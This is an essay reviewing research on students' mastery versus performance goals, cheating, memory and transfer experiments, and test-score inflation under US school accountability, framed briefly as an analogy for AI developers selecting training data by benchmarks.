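Suppose two students, Maya and Tom, each have 20 hours to revise for a history exam that will cover five of the course's ten topics. Maya works out the five from the teacher's hints and spends four hours on each. Tom spends five hours on each of two topics he loves, only one of which is in the exam, and divides the other ten hours equally among the remaining eight. Maya will probably beat him in the exam, because she has spent 20 hours on examined material and he has spent ten. Tom might win on an audit test of all ten topics, because Maya has not revised half the course, though she may have studied the other half deeply. AI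 developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to select training data by what benchmarks test.

Senko and Miles tested the idea on about 260 students in a general psychology course. The students reported their goals in the week before the first exam. Before the last exam, they reported how they studied, including how often they read things that interested them at the expense of what the course required. Mastery goals predicted more of this reading (standardised coefficient 0.21), which predicted lower grades (−0.16). Performance-approach goals predicted slightly less of it (−0.16) and higher grades (0.19). Mastery goals also predicted deep study, but deep study did not predict higher grades.

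The signs all fit the explanation, but the effect is tiny. Multiplying the two steps gives 0.21 × −0.16 ≈ −0.03. If course marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a student with mastery goals one standard deviation above average would lose about a third of a point by following their interests. By the same calculation, sticking to the required material explains only about 0.03 of the 0.19 link between performance-approach goals and grades. The true effect may be larger, because questionnaires measure such habits imprecisely, but on these figures the learning agenda is a small part of the answer.

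Other kinds of study give this some support. Senko, Belmonte and Yakhkind (2012), in *How students' achievement goals shape their beliefs about effective teaching*, asked 157 students to design an ideal professor by spending an imaginary $20 on nine qualities. They could spend at most $10 on each quality, so they had to decide which ones they needed most. Students with stronger performance goals tended to spend more on clear presentation and on clear guidance about how to succeed, while those with stronger mastery goals tended to spend more on intellectual challenge and expertise. These are preferences about an imaginary teacher, and a student who values exam hints may not use them well.

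In an experiment by Poortvliet and colleagues, people exchanged ideas about a problem with someone secretly working for the experimenters. Those told to outperform others used more of this person's good ideas and fewer of the bad ones than those told to improve. This is better evidence that competition makes people pay attention to what will count, because the experimenters assigned the goals.

Effort may matter more than the choice of topics. Harder goals tend to make people work more. In two experiments, Senko and Harackiewicz found that people saw normative goals as more challenging than mastery goals and felt more pressure to perform with normative goals. In one of the experiments, people given a difficult mastery goal did as well as people given a normative goal, though making mastery goals harder also reduced interest. Elliot and colleagues' findings on effort and persistence fit this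 explanation, as do the longer hours of the students in Hanoi who knew their rank.

Most students who aim to outperform others don't seem to switch to merely trying to avoid doing worse than them. Nicholls predicted in the 1980s that students who failed to outperform others might make this switch and then study badly. Senko and colleagues found the expected shift in only one of ten studies that measured students' goals more than once during a course. In the two studies that counted individual students, 4% and 0% switched. The few students who are repeatedly told they are doing badly may still switch.

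### Cheating

Cheating can raise a mark without any learning. The evidence that students with mastery goals cheat less is stronger than the evidence that students with performance goals cheat more.

The preregistered meta-analysis *Academic cheating, achievement orientations, and culture values* combined 80 studies from 27 countries, with 40,867 participants. The average correlation with cheating was −0.16 for learning orientation, which closely resembles having mastery goals, and 0.09 for performance orientation. Both correlations varied with the country's cultural values.

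The link between students' goals and cheating also depends on how researchers measure cheating. Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues, in *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty*, found signs that performance goals went with more cheating when researchers observed behaviour or asked about intentions, but not when students reported their own past cheating. Perhaps this is because people who want to look able are reluctant to admit cheating. Students who claim mastery goals to make a good impression may also deny cheating, which would exaggerate the link between mastery and honesty.

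Experiments avoid some of these problems, but their results have been inconsistent. Senko and colleagues describe two that found more cheating under performance goals than under mastery goals. *The effect of performance goals and evaluation standard on cheating* (Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent series, including a preregistered online study of 253 people, that varied both the goal and the standard for judging results on an aptitude test. The effects differed with the type of cheating and the setting. If performance goals do make students cheat, the effect is probably small or limited to particular circumstances.

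### The reason behind a goal

Students can have different reasons for the same goal. Urdan and Mestas interviewed students who had agreed with a normative item on a questionnaire. About half said they wanted to make a good impression, while others wanted to feel proud or enjoyed competing.

Janke (2024), in *Dynamic or Static Goal Regulation*, reviews research that considers students' goals together with their reasons for pursuing them. The main distinction is between autonomous reasons, such as interest or personal values, and controlled reasons, such as pressure from other people or the wish to avoid guilt. A child who tries to master fractions because she finds them interesting has the same goal as one who does it to make her parents proud, but only the first has an autonomous reason.

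Janke finds that mastery aims go mainly with autonomous reasons, while performance aims can go with either kind of reason. A survey that compares mastery-minded students with competitive ones therefore probably also compares students who chose their goal freely with some who felt pushed into it. Some of the harm researchers attribute to competition may come from pressure, as it seems to have among the children Grolnick and Ryan graded.

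A student's reason for adopting a mastery goal can also affect how well the goal predicts grades. Darnon and colleagues found that university students picked mastery goals over performance goals when asked which would please their teacher more. Dompnier, Darnon and Butera found that mastery goals predicted achievement more strongly among students who were not trying to please. So some of the weak correlations between mastery goals and grades may come from students who say they want to learn because it's the right thing to say.

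Researchers disagree about how much students' reasons for pursuing an aim add to knowing the aim itself. One view is that any aim can serve any reason, so the combination matters. Janke objects that if mastery aims almost always depend on interest, asking about reasons adds little new information. If any reason will do, a teacher could encourage mastery goals by rewarding pupils for learning, but if mastery depends on interest, the reward might weaken that interest and the mastery goal with it.

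## Memory and transfer when experimenters assign the goal

Surveys can't show whether a goal causes good or bad learning, because students who choose different goals also differ in other ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning goals at random, usually with a few sentences of instruction before a task. In *Striving for Excellence Sometimes Hinders High Achievers*, an experiment on arithmetic, some students read that they should "perform better than the majority of students", while others read instructions meant to make the task seem interesting and useful.

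Instructions like these can change more than the goal. The students told to compete also read that they should show their abilities, so they had both a normative goal (outperforming others) and an appearance goal (looking able). They knew that the experimenters would assess them, while the mastery instructions avoided mentioning a score. Any difference in the groups' performance could therefore come from the assessment rather than the wish to win. Pressure could explain the results of experiments on grades in the same way.

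### Remembering now and remembering later

If competitive students memorise, a performance goal should improve memory for facts, at least for a while. In two experiments, Murayama and Elliot (2011, *Achievement motivation and memory*) gave people either a mastery-approach or a performance-approach goal and used immediate and delayed recognition tests.

They used a remember–know test. People study a list of items, such as words, and later pick them out from a mixture of old and new ones. For each item they recognise, they also say whether they "remember" it or only "know" it. Someone remembers "lemon" if they can recall a detail of seeing it, such as picturing a lemon tree or noticing that it came straight after "violin". They only know it if they feel sure it was on the list but can't recall any such detail.

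People with performance goals gave more correct "remember" answers on the immediate test, while people with mastery goals gave more on the delayed test. The goals had no consistent effect on "know" answers and no effect on overall recognition. Two people could, for example, each recognise 30 words out of 40, but one might recall details about 20 of them and the other about only ten.

Murayama and Elliot think mastery goals lead people to connect the items, while performance goals lead them to focus on each item separately. Connections would help after a delay because one item can bring another to mind. This would also explain why cramming works for a test tomorrow but not for one next month. However, a recognition test doesn't measure what connections people made.

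Ikeda, Castel and Murayama (2015), in *Mastery-Approach Goals Eliminate Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, looked for the connections indirectly. When people practise recalling "apple" as an example of a fruit, they often become worse at recalling "banana". This retrieval-induced forgetting is weaker when people have mentally linked the two words, so mastery goals should reduce it if they promote such links.

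In three online experiments, 209 people studied 36 words from six categories. They then practised recalling half of the words from four of the categories, did maths problems for three minutes and tried to recall everything. The mastery group's aim was to develop their mental abilities, and they expected to learn their scores. The performance group's aim was to outscore other people, and they expected to learn their rank. The average results were:

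| Goal | Practised words | Other words in the same categories | Words in unpractised categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery-approach | 67% | 55% | 56% |
| Performance-approach | 68% | 55% | 61% |

The performance group showed the usual forgetting, recalling 55% of the words that competed with practised ones and 61% of those that did not. The mastery group recalled both kinds of word at almost the same rate. Ikeda and colleagues conclude that mastery goals eliminated the forgetting.

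On average, both groups recalled the competing words equally often, so mastery goals don't seem to have protected those words from being forgotten. The gap between the competing words and words from the unpractised categories was larger in the performance group because that group recalled more of the latter. The difference between the two groups' gaps was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.05), and the study had no comparison group without a goal. Ikeda and colleagues point out that people without assigned goals usually show this kind of forgetting, which makes the mastery group the unusual one, but that doesn't explain the equal recall of the competing words. I therefore think this is weak evidence that mastery goals make people connect what they learn.

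Rewards can also change what people notice while they work. *Goal orientation shifts attentional focus and impairs reward-motivated memory* (Skalaban, Neeson and colleagues, 2025) compared a narrow, rewarded target with a looser one, though it did not assign mastery or performance goals. People searched for objects hidden in complicated scenes. One group was training for a later round that would pay for speed, and saw their time after each search. The other group only had to find the objects. Both groups then took a surprise memory test.

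The timed group found about as many objects, taking 5.9 seconds on average instead of 7.1. But they remembered the objects less well and were worse at matching them to their scenes, even after adjusting for the shorter search times. In a second study, both groups had to name each object after finding it, and their memory scores no longer differed reliably. In a third, the rewarded task included deciding what kind of place the object belonged in. The reward made no difference on average, but the people who sped up most for it also tended to improve most at remembering the objects.

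This suggests that a reward harms memory more when people can earn it without thinking about the material. Likewise, how much a student chasing marks learns may depend on what the test requires.

### Performance across many experiments

Most experiments on assigned goals measure how well people do a task, rather than what they remember or can use elsewhere. Utman's *Performance Effects of Motivational State* (1997) combined 24 of them and found that people did better with learning goals than with performance goals. The advantage may exist only for relatively complex tasks, and it was smaller for young children. Understanding should help most on complex tasks, so this looks like good support for the original claim.

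Belenky points out that some of the experiments did not really compare the two goals. The largest effect, 2.66 standard deviations, came from a study in which some people expected their artwork to be evaluated and others did not. Another effect, of 1.77, came from Benware and Deci's comparison of students who prepared to teach with students who prepared for a test. Neither experiment shows what happens when people try to beat one another.

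Belenky also describes a 2008 review by Linnenbrink-Garcia, Tyson and Patall of 33 studies, most of which fitted the modern definitions better. About 70% found no significant difference between mastery and performance goals. Of the rest, two-thirds favoured mastery goals and one-third performance goals.

*A meta-analysis of induced achievement goals* (Noordzij, Giel and van Mierlo, 2021) is the largest analysis, covering 90 studies and 11,247 people. People assigned mastery-approach goals outperformed those assigned performance-approach goals by 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a mastery-approach goal would do better than about 61% of people with a performance-approach goal. People with mastery-approach goals also outperformed those with performance-avoidance goals (by 0.37 standard deviations) and those with no assigned goal (by 0.21). People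 with performance-approach goals did about as well as those with no assigned goal.

Noordzij and colleagues then divided the comparisons between the two approach goals by how the experimenters had worded them:

| Type of instruction | Comparisons | Advantage of mastery goals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery goal: learn the task | 30 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
| Mastery goal: improve on one's own past | 34 | 0.14 | −0.08 to 0.37 |
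| Performance goal: look able | 21 | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
| Performance goal: outperform others | 37 | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.46 |
| Either goal: stated directly | 19 | 0.62 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| Either goal: implied by the situation | 37 | 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.41 |

Noordzij and colleagues conclude that mastery goals help when the mastery goal refers to the task or when the rival goal is to outperform others. But an advantage that is significant for one standard and not for another doesn't show that the two advantages differ. When the researchers tested for such differences directly, neither the choice of mastery standard nor the choice of performance standard had a reliable effect, but stating the goal outright did.

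The figures for performance goals are still surprising. In surveys, students with normative goals tend to get better grades and those with appearance goals worse ones, but the experiments show no such advantage for normative goals. Perhaps competing helps people who choose to compete more than people who have only read instructions to do so.

The average of 0.28 also covers a very wide range of results. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.7. On that estimate, performance goals would work better than mastery goals in about a third of experiments. So a mastery goal may not help in a particular classroom, even though it helps on average.

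Better performance does not necessarily mean better learning, either. In the arithmetic experiment, performance-approach goals lowered the scores of students with high working memory capacity, who are good at holding and using several pieces of information at once. These students presumably already knew arithmetic, so the goal seems to have affected how well they used that knowledge during the session.

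### Transfer to new problems

Transfer is the outcome on which mastery goals should have the clearest advantage. McNeil and Alibali (2000), in *Learning mathematics from procedural instruction*, tested this with third- and fourth-graders and sums such as

3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __.

A child can solve this by crossing out the two 3s and adding 4 and 5, without understanding what the equals sign means. That procedure fails on

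3 + 6 + 5 = __ + 4,

where no number appears on both sides. To get 10, the child has to see that the two sides must have the same total.

McNeil and Alibali expected children with performance goals to memorise the taught procedure and misapply it to new problems, but expected children with learning goals to work out a new one.

At first, children with learning goals were more likely to gain conceptual knowledge from the lesson. Two weeks later, children with performance goals had made the same gains. Children with either goal were more likely than children with no assigned goal to extend what they knew beyond the taught procedure, at first and after two weeks. Having a goal seems to have mattered more for this than which goal it was.

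Other studies have found a clearer link between goals and transfer, but often by measuring goals that people already had. In *Motivational influences on transfer of problem-solving strategies*, Bereby-Meyer and Kaplan (2005) taught participants a strategy in two experiments. In the mastery condition, the experimenter said that the idea of the game was to learn from mistakes. In the performance condition, children heard that most players had failed but a few had been very good. Participants who reported strong performance-approach goals were less likely to transfer the strategy, regardless of their age or how able they thought they were. They were not randomly assigned the goals they reported, so other differences between participants could explain this result.

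The same is true of an experiment by Belenky and Timothy Nokes-Malach in 2012. They measured how strongly students held mastery goals for maths, then taught them some statistics. Half the students saw worked examples and practised the methods, while the other half had to invent methods. Among those who saw worked examples, each extra point on the mastery scale multiplied the odds of transfer by 4.8, which would raise a student's chance from 20% to about 55%. Among those who invented methods, each point multiplied the odds by only 1.09, which would raise the same student's chance to about 21%.

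One explanation is that inventing a method makes students think about the problem whatever their goal, while a worked example lets them copy the steps. The students who invented methods reported stronger mastery goals for the task, but these goals did not predict who transferred what they had learned.

### When the mastery prediction failed

In a 2013 experiment, Belenky instead assigned each of 105 undergraduates one of three goals, with 35 students per goal. He used similar materials but only the worked examples. The mastery group was told to develop its understanding and skill. The performance-approach group was told to do better than most other students, and that the best videos might serve as models for others. The performance-avoidance group was told to avoid doing worse than most, and that the worst videos might be used to show others what not to do.

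The transfer problem required students to compare scores from two different groups. In a similar problem before the lesson, one baseball player had hit a ball 540 feet in a year when the average home run was 420 feet and the average deviation from it was 70. Another had hit one 590 feet when the average was 450 and the average deviation 90. The second hit was longer, but the first was more exceptional for its time:

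(540 − 420) / 70 ≈ 1.71, against (590 − 450) / 90 ≈ 1.56.

After the lesson, the students saw a worked example of this calculation, did two other problems and then had to compare two driving-test scores from different teachers. The results were close to the reverse of what Belenky expected:

| Assigned goal | Some grasp of the similar problem beforehand | Solved the transfer problem | Average number of self-explanations |
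|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery-approach | 14% | 49% | 3.62 |
| Performance-approach | 43% | 69% | 3.66 |
| Performance-avoidance | 37% | 83% | 3.57 |

Chance does not easily explain the gap between the mastery and performance-avoidance groups (*p* = 0.004). The gap between the mastery and performance-approach groups is less certain (*p* = 0.09). The mastery group started out weaker, but Belenky found the same pattern after excluding everyone who had shown some grasp of the problem beforehand.

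He had also predicted that mastery goals would help by making students explain the material to themselves. To check, he recorded them thinking aloud. The groups explained equally often, and students who explained more were no more likely to solve the transfer problem. In surveys, by contrast, students with mastery goals report studying more deeply.

Of the 18 students who mentioned the worked example while solving the transfer problem, 17 succeeded. Ten of the 18 were in the performance-avoidance group, six in the mastery group and two in the performance-approach group. Looking back at the example may have helped the performance-avoidance group, but it can't explain why the performance-approach group also did well.

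Belenky suggests that the transfer problem was easier in the 2013 study than in the 2012 one. In 2012, at least ten minutes separated the problem from the worked example. In 2013, students worked at their own pace and often reached the problem sooner, with the formula fresh in their minds. Anyone who badly wanted the right answer had a good reason to reuse that formula. If Belenky is right, the problem may have tested whether students could apply a recent example more than whether they understood it.

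Another possibility is that the avoidance goal motivated students without making them anxious. Worry takes up working memory, which may be why performance-avoidance goals are usually associated with poor results. In this study, students risked only having strangers see an embarrassing video, which may not have worried them much. Belenky didn't measure anxiety, so this is a guess.

The instructions also didn't fully separate the two performance goals. Students told to avoid doing badly also wanted to do better than others, rating that goal 4.8 out of 7, compared with 2.1 in the mastery group. Each extra point on this scale was associated with 30% higher odds of transfer. The avoidance group's success may therefore have come partly from wanting to do better than others.

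A final explanation is that a goal students bring to a course differs from one an experimenter gives them for an hour. Students who want to master maths may also be more interested in it or believe more strongly that effort improves results. Those differences could produce the link between mastery goals and transfer in the 2012 study, and an experimenter can't create them with a short speech.

The claim that mastery goals cause better transfer therefore has only limited support. Belenky cites a 1998 study by Gist and Stevens that linked assigned mastery goals to better transfer from training, but the training was not in a school subject. The two experiments here that assigned goals in school subjects found either a temporary gain in understanding or worse transfer. Neither result supports the view that trying to outperform others leaves people with only memorised answers.

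A mastery advantage might take time to appear, as it did in Murayama and Elliot's memory tests. Belenky's students finished in about an hour, so his experiment can't rule this out. But McNeil and Alibali waited two weeks, and by then the children with performance goals had caught up.

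## Score inflation when schools are judged by tests

Students choose how to pursue their goals, but when a government judges schools by test results, teachers make much of that choice for them. A girl who wants only to understand fractions may spend March practising last year's test because her school needs higher scores. What she learns then depends less on her own goal than on how the school tries to raise those scores.

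Most of the evidence on score inflation comes from American schools. In the 1990s many states began to reward or punish schools for changes in their test scores, and from 2002 a federal law, the No Child Left Behind Act, extended a version of this policy nationwide. Pupils in the same places also took tests that carried no rewards, so researchers could check how much of a gain on the rewarded tests also appeared on the others. Surveys of students' goals rarely include such a check.

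E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing, warned in 1951 that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real aim of teaching (quoted in Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). The best-known version of this warning is Campbell's law, which states that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it should be monitoring (from a 1979 work quoted in Ho and Polikoff, 2025, *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*).

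The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Most people know this observation, now called Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Rewarding one task out of two

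Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model shows how score inflation can happen even if everyone is honest. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, the worker has a reason to neglect the others.

Suppose a maths teacher spends *x* hours a week on calculation, which the state tests, and *y* hours on problem solving, which it doesn't. She cares about both, though each extra hour on a topic seems less worthwhile than the one before, and long hours tire her. The state offers a reward worth *b* to her for each hour on calculation. She chooses *x* and *y* to make

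10(*x* + *y*) − *x*²/2 − *y*²/2 − (*x* + *y*)²/4 + *bx*

as large as possible. The first three terms are the value she sees in her teaching, the fourth is the cost of long hours and the last is the reward. At the best choice, a little more time on either topic would bring her no further benefit:

10 − *x* − (*x* + *y*)/2 + *b* = 0

10 − *y* − (*x* + *y*)/2 = 0.

Without a reward, she spends five hours on each topic. If *b* is 4, she spends eight hours on calculation and four on problem solving. She works two hours longer in total but spends one hour less on problem solving, because the extra calculation lessons tire her. If the timetable fixes her total at ten hours, she spends two hours less on problem solving than she would without the reward.

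Suppose also that an hour of teaching adds two points to pupils' scores on that topic, and that "maths" means the average of the two topics:

| Situation | Hours on calculation | Hours on problem solving | Change on the calculation test | Change in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Reward, longer hours possible | 8 | 4 | +6 | +2 |
| Reward, hours fixed | 7 | 3 | +4 | 0 |

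Test scores overstate the improvement in both cases, but when the teacher can work longer, her pupils do learn more maths. Rewards can therefore cause both score inflation and real learning. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage may be better than a bonus when much of the important work is hard to measure.

### Measuring score inflation

To measure inflation, researchers compare the gain on the rewarded test with the gain on an unrewarded audit test. The two tests may use different scales, so researchers first divide each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary:

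inflation = (gain on rewarded test ÷ its standard deviation) − (gain on audit test ÷ its standard deviation).

Researchers have since built a similar measure for AI models.

The usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the whole test can cover much more of a subject than one pupil could complete. Individual schools and teachers receive no NAEP scores and have little to gain from preparing for it.

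Ho and Polikoff's main example is eighth-grade maths in New York. Between 2005 and 2009, the average score rose by more than 0.5 standard deviations on the state test and by less than 0.1 on NAEP. Inflation was therefore more than 0.4 standard deviations, or over 80% of the state-test gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil of 2009 would have outscored at least 69% of the pupils of 2005 on the state test, but at most 54% on NAEP.

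New York is an extreme case. Across 26 states, scores rose between 2003 and 2005 by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on state tests and 0.03 on NAEP, an inflation of 0.09 standard deviations.

These figures can mislead if pupils' effort changes, for instance because they start to try harder on the state test. Constant low effort on NAEP would lower the score every year without affecting the gain. The gap between the two tests can also grow because weak pupils begin to miss the state test, or because schools get better at teaching topics that only the state test covers. In the last case, the extra gain on the state test is real learning.

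### The district that changed its test

The first study designed to detect score inflation made use of a change of test. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, and then it switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

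Both tests report grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, which was the national average at the time of year when the district tested. The maths results for the median school were:

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

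Official scores fell by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, then recovered. But pupils who were then given Test C scored about four months below the pupils of 1986. On comparable national norms, their scores were about six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

To check whether children try on a test that doesn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style. These children's scores were within a month of their official results, so they were evidently willing to try. The result also suggests that pupils hadn't just memorised answers, though extra practice may have helped them on the second form. Their advantage seems to have come mostly from skill specific to Test B, which helped them with new questions on that test but not with Test C.

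The researchers also wrote a test that matched Test B's content but included open-ended questions. Such questions may be harder for everybody, so the researchers calibrated the scores in two other districts. After calibration, pupils still scored seven months lower in maths on the new test than on Test B.

The reading results were less clear. Scores on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, but pupils in 1990 did about as well on Test C as on Test B. Reading scores on Test B had never recovered from the change, so Test B showed little gain that could have been inflated.

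*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the evidence relies heavily on this one study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. Readers can't check how well the tests matched. But Koretz and colleagues had to promise secrecy to get any district to take part, and another district pulled out weeks before testing because it feared the political risk. Later studies of named places don't have this weakness.

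### Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a test with rewards and sanctions for schools. It used mainly written answers and practical tasks, which many people would expect to be harder to coach students for than multiple choice. The legislature also required the test to follow NAEP's frameworks, so the two tests should have differed little in content.

Two years later, Koretz reports, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, the maths gains were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Teachers seem to have known what was happening, because in a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), they credited the early gains much more to test preparation and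 familiarity than to improved knowledge.

Texas attracted more attention because politicians and journalists described its rising scores as a miracle. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP. White fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998 but by only 0.13 on NAEP, so inflation was 0.18. The difference between the two gains was larger for black and Hispanic pupils. On the state test, these pupils appeared to be quickly catching up with white pupils, but on NAEP they fell slightly further behind.

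Some of this apparent catching up may have happened because the state test was too easy. Pupils who already get nearly everything right have little room to improve, so the others can close the gap. Klein and colleagues suspect that schools with many poor pupils also spent more time on test practice, but they had no direct measure of this.

They did find one odd result when they gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools with high averages on one of these tests tended to have high averages on the others. But a school's average on the state maths test barely predicted its average on a different maths test (a correlation of 0.02). The sample of schools was very small and not representative. Still, if the state test measured general skill in maths, one would expect a much stronger correlation.

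Texas schools did improve on NAEP. Their fourth-grade maths scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had praised the state's NAEP gains. That team's report and Klein's are partly compatible, since Texas could have improved on NAEP while its own test exaggerated the gains, though Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treats the two as directly conflicting.

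In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) helps to explain the exaggeration by analysing individual test questions. Differences in the skills and question formats on the two tests accounted for the extra gains on the state test in fourth grade, but not in eighth.

### Chicago

The most detailed evidence comes from Chicago, where low scores had consequences for both pupils and teachers starting in 1996–97. Schools went on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national average in reading. Third-, sixth- and eighth-graders had to reach minimum scores in reading and maths or go to summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year.

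*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared Chicago, which judged its schools by test scores, with other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. Chicago's scores on the test that counted rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading relative to the other cities. On a separate state test, its scores continued their earlier rise, and after adjusting for that trend, Jacob found no benefit from the policy and perhaps a slight loss. Simply subtracting the state-test result from the gain on the test that counted implies that nearly all of that gain was inflation.

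That subtraction may be too large, because newspapers had once compared schools by their state test results, and the state had used those results to put weak schools on a watch list. If teachers stopped preparing students for the state test when the city's test became more important, the loss of practice could have hidden some real learning.

Jacob also found that, in maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic calculation and number questions but by only 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. The high-stakes test emphasised basic skills more than the state test did. Pupils seem to have learned some mathematics, but mostly the basic skills that the city rewarded.

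In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on all types of question, but they gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob attributes this difference to pupils concentrating for longer. Extra guessing could account for at most 10 to 15% of the overall gains. Trying to the end of the test brings a child's score closer to her true ability without making her a better reader.

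Chicago schools also placed more pupils in special education, where many were exempt from the test or had scores that the district left out of its reports. This raises a school's average without anyone learning more, just as an AI company can look better by publishing only its best results.

### Teaching, coaching and cheating

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, proposed a classification of test preparation that Koretz later used to explain inflation. The main responses are:

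| Response | Example | What pupils learn |
|---|---|---|
| More or better teaching | An extra maths lesson each week | The subject |
| Reallocation | Practising percentages instead of graphs, which the test leaves out | More of the tested topics, less of the others |
| Coaching | Memorising number patterns that often appear in the questions | Usually little that is useful elsewhere |
| Cheating | A teacher corrects the answer sheets | Nothing |

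Supporters of accountability hope for the first response, in which teachers work longer, harder or more effectively. Pupils then improve on any reasonable test of the subject, at least until extra work brings no further gains.

Reallocation can be good or bad. If a school has been neglecting fractions and the test makes it teach them, most parents would be pleased. Inflation arises when the test gives a topic more weight than it deserves. In the example of the maths teacher who could work longer, the test gave calculation a weight of 1 and problem solving a weight of 0, while both deserved ½. To find the inflation, multiply each topic's change by the difference between its two weights and add the results:

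(1 − ½) × 6 + (0 − ½) × (−2) = 3 + 1 = 4 points.

This is the difference between the gains of 6 and 2. Her pupils are six points better at calculation, but their parents would be wrong to think the children had improved that much at maths overall.

Moving time from one subject to another doesn't inflate scores in the tested subjects, but it can still do harm. In Chicago, scores in maths and reading rose two to four times as much as scores in science and social studies, which didn't count towards promotion or probation.

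Coaching makes test scores overstate pupils' skill even in the tested topic. One test-preparation book for Massachusetts advised pupils to memorise the most common sets of whole-number side lengths for right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who does this can answer some questions on Pythagoras' theorem without knowing the theorem. Like the trick for squaring numbers ending in 5, this works only for certain numbers.

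Such tricks work because tests repeat the same kinds of question. New York had a standard on applying percentages to things like tax, discounts and interest. Over five years, 11 of the 12 test questions on it asked pupils to find a percentage of an amount, or to add that percentage to the amount or subtract it. Another standard asked pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. Four of its five questions asked for the largest of four numbers. Koretz points out that teachers could tell pupils to pick the biggest exponent and, if there was a tie, the biggest number in front, so pupils wouldn't need to know what an exponent was.

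Researchers have better evidence of teachers reallocating time than of coaching, because few studies have examined particular tests in detail. They also can't always separate the two. For example, practising percentages in the two usual forms is partly extra teaching of an important topic and partly coaching.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and that even small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated. In California, the incentive for some teachers was up to $25,000 in extra pay if their school's scores rose sharply, according to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from NBER, an American economic research organisation.

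In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt used a retest to check their statistical method for finding teachers who cheat. In spring 2002, Chicago retested more than 100 classrooms. Scores fell sharply in those the method had flagged. Other classrooms with large gains kept them, so their pupils had apparently produced the answers themselves. The retest doesn't show whether those pupils had learned the subject or had been well coached. Jacob cites an estimate that the increase in cheating after 1996 accounted for only an extremely small part of Chicago's overall improvement.

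### When audit scores rose too

Accountability also seems to have raised scores on tests that schools had little reason to prepare for. In the education policy journal Education Next, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob describe a study by Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb, which found that NAEP maths scores grew more between 1996 and 2000 in states with stronger accountability systems. The states chose their own systems, so those with stronger ones may have differed in other ways that helped their pupils.

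*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) reduced this problem by examining a law that applied nationwide. Some states already judged schools by test scores before 2002, so the law should have changed less there than in other states. Dee and Jacob compared NAEP trends in the two groups and found that the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores but not reading scores.

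Bruce Fuller and colleagues were gloomier, finding that the gap between state results and NAEP had widened since the law and that fourth-graders' progress on NAEP had slowed. These findings don't necessarily contradict Dee and Jacob's, because progress in maths might have slowed even more without the law. A comparison between groups of states is therefore more convincing than a national trend.

Kentucky's NAEP results eventually improved as well. Its fourth-grade reading score rose between 1994 and 1998, although schools had excluded some pupils with disabilities from the test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher used similar children's results on the state test to estimate how the excluded pupils would have done, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. So Kentucky may have taught children to read better in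 the end, even though its own test had greatly exaggerated its early progress.

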